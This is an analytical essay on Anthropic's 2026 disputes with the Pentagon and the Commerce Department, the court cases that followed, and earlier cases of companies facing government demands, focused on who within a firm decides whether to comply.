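Amodei (2026) refused the request on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede" to it. He objected to mass domestic surveillance on principle. The government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and he argued that AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. He objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because current models were not reliable enough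 to power them, though he wrote that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence. He added that the department had not accepted Anthropic's offer of joint research to improve their reliability.

Judging these objections takes different kinds of knowledge. Someone with no technical training can decide whether a company should help surveil Americans, but deciding when a model is reliable enough to choose targets takes test results and people who can interpret them. The weapons restriction therefore gives Anthropic's technical staff a larger role. The company could also lift that restriction as its models improve, and someone there would have to decide when.

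The Pentagon said the restrictions were unnecessary. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote that the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards*). Anthropic replied that the latest draft paired an apparent compromise with legal wording that would let officials disregard the safeguards at will.

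Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about which surveillance to allow, not just about wording. The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic-Pentagon breakdown*, drawing on reports in The New York Times and The Atlantic, says Michael pressed for permission to process commercial data on Americans, including their locations and browsing histories. Officials can buy much of this data legally, so an "all lawful uses" clause would permit its use, while Anthropic's restriction would forbid it. Anthropic offered to let the National Security Agency use Claude on classified material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in return for a binding promise that commercial data on Americans would be off limits, but the Pentagon refused.

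### The deadline and the penalties

On Friday morning, Hegseth's team was ready to remove phrases such as "as appropriate" that had weakened its earlier promises. But President Trump told Hegseth that morning that he had already written a post attacking Anthropic, and Trump published it at 3:47 p.m., 74 minutes before the deadline. The two sides kept talking, and in the last minutes Michael, on a call with Anthropic executives, demanded to speak to Amodei. They told him that Amodei was meeting his leadership team and needed more time. At 5:14 p.m. Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation on social media. Anthropic wrote that day, in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, that neither the department nor the White House had yet told it directly where the negotiations stood.

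Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during a six-month phase-out. Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. The formal letter, which arrived on 4 March, was narrower and excluded Anthropic from supplying national security systems. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) told customers that the designation restricted their use of Claude only when it was a direct part of Pentagon contracts, and announced that the company would sue.

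Much of the harm came before a judge could rule. The government's personnel office blocked Claude on the Friday, and the Treasury, the State Department and others soon did the same. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year moved its work for the Food and Drug Administration to a rival's model. Anthropic feared that the full measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence-related clients, and several billion dollars in 2026.

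Giving in at the last minute might not have spared Anthropic the penalties. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close here" on a contract. The government's lawyers later said the department feared that Anthropic could secretly alter its models whatever the contract allowed. From this the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California concluded that accepting the terms on 27 February would not have prevented the penalties. The court's conclusion may go too far, because the lawyers were defending the designation months later and Hegseth might well have relented if Amodei had signed. Still, a company has less reason to comply if it doubts that complying will end the threat.

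### Who made the decision at Anthropic

In these accounts, Amodei is the only person who gives Anthropic's answer. Sarah Heck, the head of policy, attended the February meeting with him and later described it in a court declaration. Other executives were on the Friday call, the leadership team was meeting with Amodei at the time, and Anthropic's lawyers were drafting a lawsuit that night.

The court's statement of facts does not mention a board vote, the trustees, the general counsel or the Responsible Scaling Officer, and neither do Amodei's statements or the reports by Axios, O'Brien and Toropin, and The Decoder. Those people may still have taken part, since companies seldom publish board minutes and legal advice is confidential. Amodei and his sister are directors, and the trustees reportedly advise on major decisions. The directors could have told Amodei in January how far he might go,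 and outsiders would not know. Broadband Breakfast's *Hegseth Warns Anthropic to Let Military Use the Company's AI* noted that the former White House official Chris Liddell had recently joined the board but did not report whether anyone asked for his advice.

Safety staff may also have shaped the decision. Amodei told Michael that the proposed restrictions came from Anthropic's understanding of how its models behave, including where they fail, and he presumably learned much of that from the people who test them. The negotiators also discussed keeping Claude in the cloud instead of putting it inside weapons. Anthropic rejected that idea after a brief review, because a drone can still act on the output of a model running in a distant data centre. Someone with technical knowledge probably contributed to that review.

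Officials treated the refusal as Amodei's own. Michael insisted on speaking to him personally, and wrote on X that Amodei had a "God-complex" and wanted to control the US military. Hegseth named Amodei when announcing the designation. If the board had voted on the refusal and published the result, officials would have found it harder to blame the refusal on Amodei's vanity, though they could still have attacked the company.

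Relying on one spokesman also made his mistakes more damaging. Hours after the penalties, Amodei wrote to staff that OpenAI's agreed safeguards were "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the department of lying. The message leaked on 4 March, and he apologised for its tone the next day. The government's lawyers later cited it in court, although the article containing it appeared only after Hegseth had made his formal decision. They also relied on an unnamed Anthropic executive's comment to a software supplier about a military operation. A company that divides the authority to refuse among several people would have to be careful about which of them talked to outsiders.

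### Investors and Amazon's silence

Officials can also pressure a company through other businesses. Amazon had invested billions in Anthropic, which was also the largest user of Amazon's Trainium AI chips. In *Anthropic's investors don't have its back in its fight with the Pentagon*, Albergotti (2026) reported that Anthropic came up when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, met Hegseth, and that Jassy declined to take Anthropic's side. The account came from two people briefed on the meeting, and Amazon would not comment. Albergotti did not report that Hegseth asked Jassy for anything, so the account does not show that he threatened Anthropic through an investor. But Hegseth would have learned from the meeting that one of Anthropic's largest backers was unwilling to defend it.

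Other investors' silence is harder to interpret. One told Albergotti that speaking up might anger the administration further. Another said Anthropic had asked its investors to say nothing, which suggests that their silence was partly the company's strategy.

The investors who did speak were divided over Anthropic's position. Mathews (2026), in *Anthropic’s investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff*, interviewed six people who had invested in the company. J.D. Russell of Alpha Funds respected its position but said it had to be realistic about adversaries who were developing such weapons and surveillance with fewer limits. Jacques Tohme of Amerocap disagreed with it. Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital expected the dispute to help Anthropic overall, and said Amodei had done the right thing even if it didn't help. Privately, the investment firms Lightspeed and Iconiq contacted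 other investors to look for a solution, and Jassy reportedly met Amodei.

The investors had influence mainly because Anthropic might want more money from them later, but it had just raised $30 billion. A developer about to run out of cash would have had to listen to them much more closely. The refusal also brought in customers, which gave investors who feared for the business some reason to wait. Claude became the most downloaded app in Apple's and Android's stores, and Anthropic said more people signed up on the following Monday than on any previous day.

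### OpenAI's agreement

Sam Altman negotiated OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon himself. According to The New York Times, as cited by The Decoder, he called Michael on 25 February, the day after Hegseth's ultimatum, and they had a rough framework within a day. Officials may therefore have had a replacement for Claude in mind when Amodei refused. Altman settled the last details by phone at about 10 p.m. on Friday and then announced the deal on X.

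OpenAI accepted the "all lawful purposes" language that Anthropic had rejected. In return, it kept the right to build technical guardrails based on its own safety principles. Its models would run only in the cloud, which OpenAI argued "fully" ruled out autonomous weapons because those would need a model on the device. Anthropic had considered this arrangement and thought it inadequate. Altman said the agreement also prohibited domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and that the department already reflected these principles in law and policy.

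The two companies put the power to refuse in different places. Anthropic wanted specific promises in the contract, although it could not see how the department used Claude or switch off a model it had delivered. OpenAI agreed to broader uses but kept control of the safeguards on a system it runs. That control may let it stop a misuse that Anthropic would never have detected. But OpenAI's leaders would then have to decide, probably in private, whether to block a use that the contract treats as lawful and an important customer wants.

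The exact wording also matters. Sarah Shoker, who led OpenAI's geopolitics team until June 2025, noted that OpenAI ruled out letting its technology "direct" autonomous weapons. A model could still be part of such a weapon if something else made the final decision. Shoker believes the leading AI companies keep their policies on military use vague to give their leaders flexibility. She included Anthropic in her criticism because Amodei's statement left room for fully autonomous weapons once the technology is reliable enough.

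In March, Altman promised to add wording that covered only intentional surveillance of Americans. It might not cover a case where officials bought a large dataset for another purpose and it happened to contain Americans' records. Accounts of the negotiation mention neither OpenAI's board nor its Safety and Security Committee, but as at Anthropic, they may have been consulted in private.

Amodei's refusal kept Claude out of the uses he objected to, at least under Anthropic's contracts. But the Pentagon could still buy a comparable model elsewhere, and Musk's xAI had recently agreed to bring Grok into classified systems. A company's refusal prevents less when more of its rivals are willing to accept the demand, no matter who inside the company refuses.

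### Two lawsuits with different results

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the department had used two different laws to exclude it. The table shows how the cases went.

| | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the exclusion | A 2010 defence procurement law | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
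| First ruling | 26 March: blocked the penalties | 8 April: refused to suspend the exclusion |
| Main ruling | 27 August: mostly for Anthropic | 25 September: for the department, 2–1 |
| What followed | The government had appealed the March order, and that appeal was on hold in August | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and its request was pending in November |

The March injunction blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's ban on dealing with Anthropic and the designation under the 2010 law. It did not require the department to use Claude or prevent it from changing suppliers. The government appealed the injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, but did not ask for an emergency suspension. Both sides then agreed to pause the appeal until the Washington court ruled.

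The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, left the exclusion under the 2018 law in force but agreed to hear the case quickly. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's choice of AI suppliers during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. So by early April Anthropic had won protection from the broadest penalties but was still shut out of Pentagon work.

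The government at first claimed that Anthropic might have a secret way into military systems. By the time the San Francisco judge ruled in August, the government accepted that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings people cannot fully inspect, and argued only that it could not trust the company. The judge held that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them in public, and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. She rejected a separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers.

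The D.C. Circuit, by contrast, ruled against Anthropic in the same dispute. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found that the department had "ample support" for treating continued use of Claude as a security risk, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, Katsas and Rao had suggested that AI's unpredictability could justify the department's concern, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

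Differences between the two laws partly explain the different results. The 2010 law covers the risk of sabotage by an "adversary", while the 2018 law covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person", which makes it easier to apply to an American supplier with no ties to an enemy. But the judges also disagreed on the constitutional question. The San Francisco court found unlawful retaliation, and a month later the D.C. Circuit found that Hegseth had stayed within constitutional limits.

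Anthropic petitioned for rehearing on 13 October, arguing that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. If the September decision stands, officials can threaten the next developer with this label and cite a ruling that upheld it.

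The lawsuits also show why the power to disclose matters. Anthropic's free-speech claim succeeded in San Francisco because Amodei had argued his case in public. The judge noted that no one in the government had raised a supply-chain risk until the dispute reached the press, and found that Anthropic's public stance had provoked the penalties. On that view, a private refusal might have brought a milder response, but Anthropic would have had a weaker case if officials had punished it anyway. Whoever decides to refuse a government demand should therefore also decide whether to do so publicly.

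### The export-control order

Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter cited national security and told the company to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. A US official confirmed that Commerce had sent the letter, Bloomberg Government reported in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

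Anthropic published its reply the same evening. It switched off both models for every customer, including Americans, to be sure of complying. A company that cannot tell its users' nationalities has little other choice. Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls that distinguish users by nationality. A developer that already had such controls could have obeyed the letter and kept serving Americans. These controls make it easier for developers to comply, but also easier for officials to issue narrower orders that few customers would notice.

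Anthropic disputed the order's reasoning. The letter gave no details, but the company believed officials were worried about a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. From what officials had told it orally, the technique amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same and that cyber defenders relied on this ability every day. It had tested Fable's safeguards with the US and UK governments for thousands of hours, and no tester had found a method that bypassed them broadly. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no frontier developer could release a new model.

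Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in reaching that conclusion. It also accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set out in statute, but complained that officials had not followed one. The company therefore complied with the binding order without conceding that officials were right. That would be much harder with a contract term, because signing a contract means agreeing to its terms.

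### Why the legal form changed the choice

| | Pentagon demand in February | Commerce order in June |
|---|---|---|
| What officials wanted | Permission for more uses of Claude | Less access to two models |
| Legal form | A contract term, backed by threats | An export-control directive |
| Time to answer | Three days | None stated; Anthropic acted within hours |
| If the company did nothing | The existing limits stayed, but penalties could follow | It would break the law |
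| Anthropic's answer | Refused, then sued | Complied, then argued |

In February Anthropic could lawfully refuse, but had to weigh how much it would suffer for doing so. In June, refusing would have broken the law unless Anthropic could show that the order was invalid. Wilfully violating US export controls is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison for an individual, so a refusal would have put employees at risk as well as the company. Neither the directors nor anyone with a veto over concessions could properly have kept the models running.

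Going to court was also less promising. The main export-control statute exempts Commerce's decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law under which judges usually review federal agencies. Anthropic had relied on that law for part of its San Francisco case. It could still have argued that the order was unconstitutional or exceeded Commerce's powers. But a judge would probably have deferred to the government on a security question at first, and Anthropic would have had to keep the models off while it waited.

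This left management with fewer decisions: how widely to shut the models down, whether to object in public, and how to get the order lifted. The general counsel's view was probably important, because the company first had to know whether the letter was legally binding. But Anthropic's statement names no one, so outsiders cannot tell whether Amodei, the general counsel or the board made the final decision.

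Anthropic also found Commerce's demand less objectionable. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude in ways the company considered wrong or unsafe, while Commerce wanted fewer people to use a powerful model. Withdrawing a model costs money but rarely harms anyone the way a mistaken drone strike would. Anthropic might have complied quickly with a mere request to limit access if officials had shown it good evidence of danger.

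### Shutting foreign employees out of the models

US export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. A letter about customers abroad can therefore also apply to a foreign researcher in San Francisco. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered Anthropic employees who were not US citizens.

This could weaken a company's ability to judge the demand. To challenge Commerce's reasoning, Anthropic had to try the reported technique and compare Fable with other models. If the engineer who designed Fable's cyber safeguards were a Canadian citizen, she could explain her earlier tests and discuss the published letter with colleagues, but could not run the new test that might prove officials wrong. A foreign director or trustee could still vote on the company's response but could not check the evidence directly.

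A broad rule on nationality works like a security clearance, though without the secrecy. It removes some of the company's experts from the work, so officials do not have to single out opponents. The remaining experts may be capable, but a developer that employs many foreign researchers might have only a few citizens who know a given safeguard well. One precaution is to keep detailed test records and ensure that at least one citizen on each safety team could repeat the tests.

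Anthropic sent senior technical employees to Washington that weekend in June to argue against the controls, according to Fortune (2026). They may have had no vote on whether to comply, but the company was relying on their expertise to get the order reversed. In February, its public negotiators had been the chief executive and the head of policy.

Anthropic had also lost some of its bargaining power. The Defense Department announced that week that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models. Hegseth wrote on X that "every passing day" showed the department had been right to remove the company. His post does not show that Commerce acted to punish Anthropic, which had briefed several agencies on Mythos in April and held what it called constructive talks with the White House. But Anthropic had reason to question Commerce's motives because it was already in court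 against the Defense Department.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after the letter. Anthropic's directors had a better chance to take part during those 18 days than in the first few hours. If the company offered extra testing, tighter safeguards or new reports to get its models back, it was bargaining again, even though the talks began with a binding order. Each of these promises could outlast the controls and affect how Anthropic releases later models. A board that left the shutdown to management could still have insisted on approving those promises.

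### What two demands on one company can show

Anthropic gave both answers less than four months apart, so they are decent evidence that a demand's legal form affects whether a developer complies. But officials also wanted different things each time, the penalties differed, and by June Anthropic was already fighting the government in court and preparing to sell shares. It is impossible to say how much each factor contributed.

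The February refusal shows that a chief executive can defy the Pentagon, lose customers and keep the job. Amodei had unusual advantages, including new funding, a product the military badly wanted and co-founders who shared his views. A hired manager at a company short of money would have much less protection against the same threat.

Neither dispute tested Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Nobody is known to have asked the trustees to stop a concession or replace a director, and because Amodei refused, they had no concession to correct. If he had wanted to give in, the trustees might have intervened effectively, or they might have acted too late. A future chief executive could use the same freedom to accept "all lawful uses" within three days.

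The disputes are poor evidence about capture for a similar reason. Nothing in them suggests that Amodei took a private favour or refused in order to hide misconduct. Anthropic gained admirers and customers, but a benefit to the company is not capture. Testing for capture would require a case in which a leader's personal interests diverged from the company's.

Public cases are a biased sample of government demands. People learned of the February demand because the talks leaked and Amodei refused openly, and they learned of the June order because two models stopped working. When an executive quietly agrees to an official's request, there may be no lawsuit, statement or outage to reveal it. OpenAI's talks with Michael stayed private until they had nearly produced a contract, and Anthropic had given up most of its military restrictions before the public heard about the two it kept.

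## What happened when other companies faced government demands

Companies faced government demands long before anyone built a frontier AI model, and court records, leaks and executives' own accounts show part of how they decided whether to obey. Usually one or two people gave the company's answer. When the demand was secret, colleagues who might have objected learned of it late or never.

| Case | Who decided | Who else knew | What officials threatened | What followed |
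|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwest, 2001 | The chief executive, by his own account | Unclear | Loss of contracts, he alleged | Qwest refused; a jury later convicted him of insider trading |
| Yahoo, 2007–08 | Unclear; its lawyers fought the case | A secret court | Fines from $250,000 a day | Yahoo lost and complied |
| Lavabit, 2013 | The owner | His lawyer, in part | Fines of $5,000 a day | He gave up the keys and closed the service |
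| Yahoo, 2015 | The chief executive and general counsel, reportedly | Email engineers, but not the security chief | Nothing known beyond the demand itself | Yahoo complied; the security chief left |
| Apple, 2016 | The chief executive and senior colleagues | The public | Enforcement of a court order | The FBI found another way in |
| US law firms, 2025 | Firm leaders and partners | The public | Loss of clearances, contracts and access | Four sued and won; nine settled |

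### Qwest and the contracts it did not get

Joseph Nacchio ran the telephone company Qwest until 2002. In 2006 his lawyer said that officials had asked Qwest for access to customers' phone records in autumn 2001, and that Nacchio told his staff to refuse after learning that the officials had no warrant and were reluctant to seek one. In court papers made public in 2007, Nacchio described an earlier refusal, at a meeting with the National Security Agency (NSA) in February 2001. He alleged that the agency then withheld classified work worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

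Nacchio made the allegation while fighting insider trading charges. In spring 2001 he had sold about $52 million of Qwest shares after colleagues warned him that the company would struggle to meet its revenue targets. Emptywheel's *Did Nacchio Lie, or Just Misunderstand?* (2007) relayed his defence that he had been optimistic because he knew Qwest was in line for top-secret contracts. The trial judge excluded the classified evidence, and a jury convicted him on 19 counts.

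On appeal in 2008, Judge McConnell ordered a new trial in *U.S. v. Nacchio* because the trial judge had excluded an expert witness. But he rejected the argument about secret contracts, writing that even if the classified evidence proved everything Nacchio claimed, "it could not exonerate Mr. Nacchio" (quoted in Technology Liberation Front, 2008). An insider who has good news he cannot disclose must stop trading, and may not use that news to excuse selling on bad news he has also kept from investors. The full court then reconsidered the case and affirmed the conviction 5–4 in 2009, with Judge Holmes writing for the majority in *Opinion on Rehearing En Banc*.

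The courts found Nacchio's retaliation claim irrelevant to the charges and never decided whether it was true. He may have been right about the surveillance even though he was guilty of insider trading. Press reports supported his account that Qwest refused, and USA Today reported that the company kept refusing after he left. But the claim that the NSA punished Qwest rests largely on his word.

More witnesses would have helped Nacchio. If he had taken the request to directors with clearances, and counsel had recorded their advice, other people could have confirmed what the NSA wanted and when. His case also shows the risk of relying on a chief executive to refuse alone. A leader with something to hide is easier to threaten, and can later present a legitimate prosecution as revenge.

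### Yahoo's two answers

Yahoo's first refusal is much better documented. In 2007 Congress let the government direct communications companies to help collect, without individual warrants, the messages of people it believed to be abroad. Yahoo refused, and the government asked the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to enforce its directives. Ron Bell, Yahoo's general counsel when the case's papers were released in 2014, wrote that the company "had to fight every step of the way" (Feeney 2014).

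The court ruled against Yahoo in April 2008, partly on the basis of classified papers that Yahoo's lawyers could not see. When Yahoo still refused to comply, the government asked for a fine of at least $250,000 a day, doubling each week, according to Jobs & Hire's *U.S. Threatened Hefty Fines To Make Yahoo Hand Over User Data* (2014). At that rate, the fines would have totaled about $1.8 billion after ten weeks and exceeded Yahoo's 2007 revenue of about $7 billion after twelve. Yahoo began complying in May and lost its appeal in August.

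Hardly any company could have held out against such fines, whoever inside it made the decision. Yahoo's lawyers did get two courts to examine the demand, which would not have happened if the company had complied. But after they lost, the government used the ruling to press other technology companies to comply, according to The Intercept (2014), citing The Washington Post. A developer that challenges a secret order therefore risks weakening its rivals' position as well as its own, and the rivals may not know the case exists.

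By 2015 Marissa Mayer was Yahoo's chief executive and Bell was its general counsel. Fortune (2016) carried a Reuters report that Yahoo had secretly built software to scan customers' incoming email for US intelligence officials. Former employees told Reuters that Mayer and Bell had gone directly to the company's email engineers. The security team found the software in May 2015 and at first thought hackers had broken in. The sources said that Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer, resigned when he learned that Mayer had approved it. He told his staff that a programming flaw could have let hackers read stored emails.

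Parts of this account are disputed. Yahoo at first said only that it complied with US law, DW reported, and then called the article misleading and said that no such scanning existed on its systems. Three days after the first report, a Fortune commentary argued that Reuters had overstated the government's demand and was apparently wrong about why Stamos left.

If Reuters was broadly right, Mayer and Bell gave up a chance to contest the demand without hearing from Stamos, the person best able to explain its dangers. Some employees thought Yahoo could have won, according to TRT World's *Yahoo reportedly monitored emails for US government*, though the company's defeat in 2008 gave Mayer and Bell some reason to doubt that. Even if Yahoo had no choice, telling Stamos might have allowed him to catch the flaw before the software went live, and his team would not have spent time searching for intruders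 who did not exist.

### An owner who closed his company and a company that fought in public

Ladar Levison owned Lavabit, an encrypted email service in Texas. In summer 2013 the FBI wanted information about one of his customers, almost certainly Edward Snowden, the former NSA contractor who had leaked details of the agency's surveillance programmes. Levison did not object to every government demand. Emptywheel's *The Known Details on the Lavabit Demand* quotes an interview in which he described what he did if information was unencrypted and officers had a court order: "I hand it over."

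This time the FBI wanted Lavabit's encryption key, which Just Security explained would have exposed every other customer's email too. Levison later wrote that officials served him with legal papers seven times in the first two weeks. According to Emptywheel, they also barred him from telling his lawyer about some of their demands. He first supplied the keys as a printout in tiny type, and the judge fined him $5,000 a day until he produced a usable copy. In August he handed one over and closed Lavabit so that there would be no more email to decrypt. An appeals court upheld the contempt finding in 2014.

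The closure protected customers' future messages, but the EFF, a digital-rights group that praised Levison, noted that some users had lost access to email they did not have elsewhere. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Lavabit E-Mail Service Shut Down*, contrasted a business that one person owns with a public corporation that answers to shareholders. Levison could close Lavabit because he owned it. A hired chief executive who tried to close a listed company would probably be fired before the shutdown. Mark Zuckerberg has enough votes to close Meta, but he would give up far more than Levison did.

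Apple had more money than Lavabit and could argue its case openly. In December 2015 two attackers killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and the FBI recovered an iPhone that one of them had used. On 16 February 2016 a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would remove the phone's limits on guessing its passcode. Within hours, Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, published a letter opposing the order because he thought the software could open other iPhones. Apple then asked the judge to withdraw the order. Cook led the public campaign and the general counsel, Bruce Sewell, defended the company's position before Congress, but Apple did not announce any board vote.

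Apple had reportedly asked the FBI to make its request under seal. Officials made it public instead, which let Cook appeal to customers and other technology companies for support and let Apple's engineers discuss the demand. Several engineers told The New York Times that they might resign rather than write the software. Apple estimated that the work would take six to ten people two to four weeks, so a few refusals could have delayed it.

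In March the Justice Department suggested that it might instead demand Apple's source code and the electronic signature that makes an iPhone accept new software. It cited as precedent the ruling against Lavabit, a tiny company that had at first argued its case without a lawyer.

The courts never settled whether Apple had to help the FBI unlock the phone. The day before a hearing on 22 March, the government told the judge that an outside party had offered a way into it, and a week later it dropped the case. A magistrate judge in Brooklyn had already sided with Apple in a case about a different iPhone. Apple's refusal succeeded partly because the FBI could get into the phone without its help.

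Tom's Guide's *Yahoo Spied On User Emails for US Government* contrasted Apple, which "stood firm", with Yahoo, which "caved". That is a little hard on Yahoo's leaders. The demand was secret, they had already lost an earlier case in a secret court, and they could not ask the public for help.

### Law firms that settled and law firms that sued

In spring 2025 President Trump signed executive orders against law firms linked to his political opponents. The orders sought to strip the firms' lawyers of security clearances, keep them out of federal buildings and cancel government contracts, according to States United's *Perkins Coie LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice*. They also required federal contractors to disclose whether they had hired the firms, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court allows DOJ to proceed with appeal over law firm executive orders*. That requirement pressured the firms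 through their clients, much as the supply-chain designation later pressured Anthropic through its customers.

Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey sued over the Trump administration's executive orders targeting them, and each won a permanent injunction. Nine other law firms settled. Together they offered nearly $1 billion of free legal work, and some agreed to change their diversity programmes, according to Best Law Firms' *Trump Administration Hopes to Revive Executive Orders Targeting Law Firms*.

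The firms that sued still had to defend their wins on appeal. The Justice Department said on 2 March 2026 that it would drop its appeals, but four days later it filed its *Brief for Appellants* (2026). A federal appeals court heard the cases in May. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders* reports that one lawyer who followed the hearing thought the government's best hope was to revive the part of the orders on security clearances. A company could therefore win almost all of its case and still lose the clearances it needs for classified work.

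Settling brought quicker relief, at least for Paul Weiss, the first firm to do it. Trump withdrew the order against it within a day. Paul Weiss promised $40 million of free work, but the eight firms that settled after it promised $100 million or $125 million each. Schelling's theory would predict something like this, because a party that gives in once shows others what to ask for. Masnick (2026) wrote in July that one commentator thought the settlements had not turned out so badly for the firms, but that the deals were now causing new disputes with Trump.

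There is little evidence on whether the way partners decided explains why some firms sued, because the firms have not published votes or minutes. Ownership probably does not explain it. All thirteen firms are partnerships, and US professional rules generally stop nonlawyers from owning a law firm. WilmerHale (2026) told the appeals court that no corporation owned 10% or more of it. Neither the firms that sued nor the others had an investor like Amazon or Microsoft.

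But partners can leave and take their clients with them. If enough leave, a firm can collapse in weeks. Brad Karp, Paul Weiss's chairman, negotiated with Trump in person. He told colleagues afterwards that the order could easily have destroyed the firm, that clients were nervous even about a firm that won in court, and that rivals were trying to recruit its lawyers. A leader who cannot count on colleagues to stay has a strong reason to settle. Fear of departures can also discourage a settlement, if partners would leave over it. Several well-known Paul Weiss litigators left to start their own firm two months after the deal, though they did not publicly blame it.

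Whether a firm had received an order seems to explain more. Five of the thirteen firms had received one, and four of those sued. The other eight settled before Trump had signed an order against them, so they had little to challenge in court. The kind of work a firm did probably mattered too. Susman Godfrey only handles litigation, while several of the firms that settled earned much of their money from mergers, which often need government approval. Law360's *Boutique Firms Emerge As Trump Admin's 'Achilles' Heel'* found small firms less afraid of retribution than some large ones.

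Paul Weiss does not fully fit this explanation, because it had an order to challenge. Two days before Trump signed that order, a judge had blocked much of a similar one against Perkins Coie. Karp's account suggests that he doubted a court could protect the firm from its clients' fears. The firms that sued drew a different lesson from his decision and cited the deal in their own appeal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump-Targeted Law Firms Fight DOJ Bid to Revive Orders* (2026).

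### Ben & Jerry's and the limits of a mission guardian

None of these companies had a separate body to protect its mission. The ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's had an independent board under the agreement by which Unilever bought it in 2000. *Declaration of Ben Cohen* (Cohen, 2022), which the company's co-founder gave to a court, includes that agreement. Most of the directors chose their own successors, and Unilever could remove one of these directors only if a majority of them asked it to. The board had primary responsibility for the company's social mission and could block the chief executive's decisions on products, marketing and use of the trademark. Unilever controlled the finances and appointed the chief executive after consulting the board.

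The arrangement worked for about two decades. According to the Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), which gives the independent directors' side, the directors prevented a factory closure and resisted cheaper ingredients. The brief quotes a former Unilever lawyer as saying that Unilever couldn't "run out the clock".

In 2021 Ben & Jerry's said it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory. Israel's prime minister warned the chief executive of its owner, Unilever, of severe consequences, and several US states said they would sell their Unilever investments under laws against boycotts of Israel. These governments put pressure on Unilever, which had the money at stake, rather than on the Ben & Jerry's directors who had made the decision. In 2022 Unilever sold the Israeli business to a local licensee without the directors'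 consent. The directors sued, but a judge refused to block the sale because they had not shown that it would cause irreparable harm, Just Food reported. The two sides settled that December, and Unilever promised to respect the directors' authority.

The directors allege that Unilever then undermined them in other ways. It blocked statements calling for a ceasefire in Gaza and one on Trump's inauguration day. An executive told the chief executive of Ben & Jerry's, Dave Stever, "You need to fix your board", and threatened to dismiss him if the board did not change. In March 2025 Unilever moved to replace Stever and gave the directors four days to respond. It also withheld money from the company's charitable foundation. The brief says that Unilever's general counsel offered the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, a prominent post at a new charity with millions of dollars in funding if she resigned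 and the directors dropped their lawsuit, and that Unilever would publicise accusations against her if she refused.

That would be "silver or lead" in the sense Dal Bó and colleagues describe, but Unilever denied censoring Ben & Jerry's and said that Stever had resigned voluntarily, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026) reported that Magnum, the company Unilever spun off in December 2025 to hold its ice cream brands, has called Mittal "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional".

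Within ten days of the spin-off, Magnum adopted new rules on who could serve as an independent director, including a nine-year limit that counted past service. It removed Mittal at once and told two others they would have to leave by the end of the year. The merger agreement did not let the owner dismiss these directors, so Magnum disqualified them instead. Term limits are common and can be sensible, since directors whom nobody can replace may become complacent or pursue their own causes. But the directors say most of those forced out had served less than nine years.

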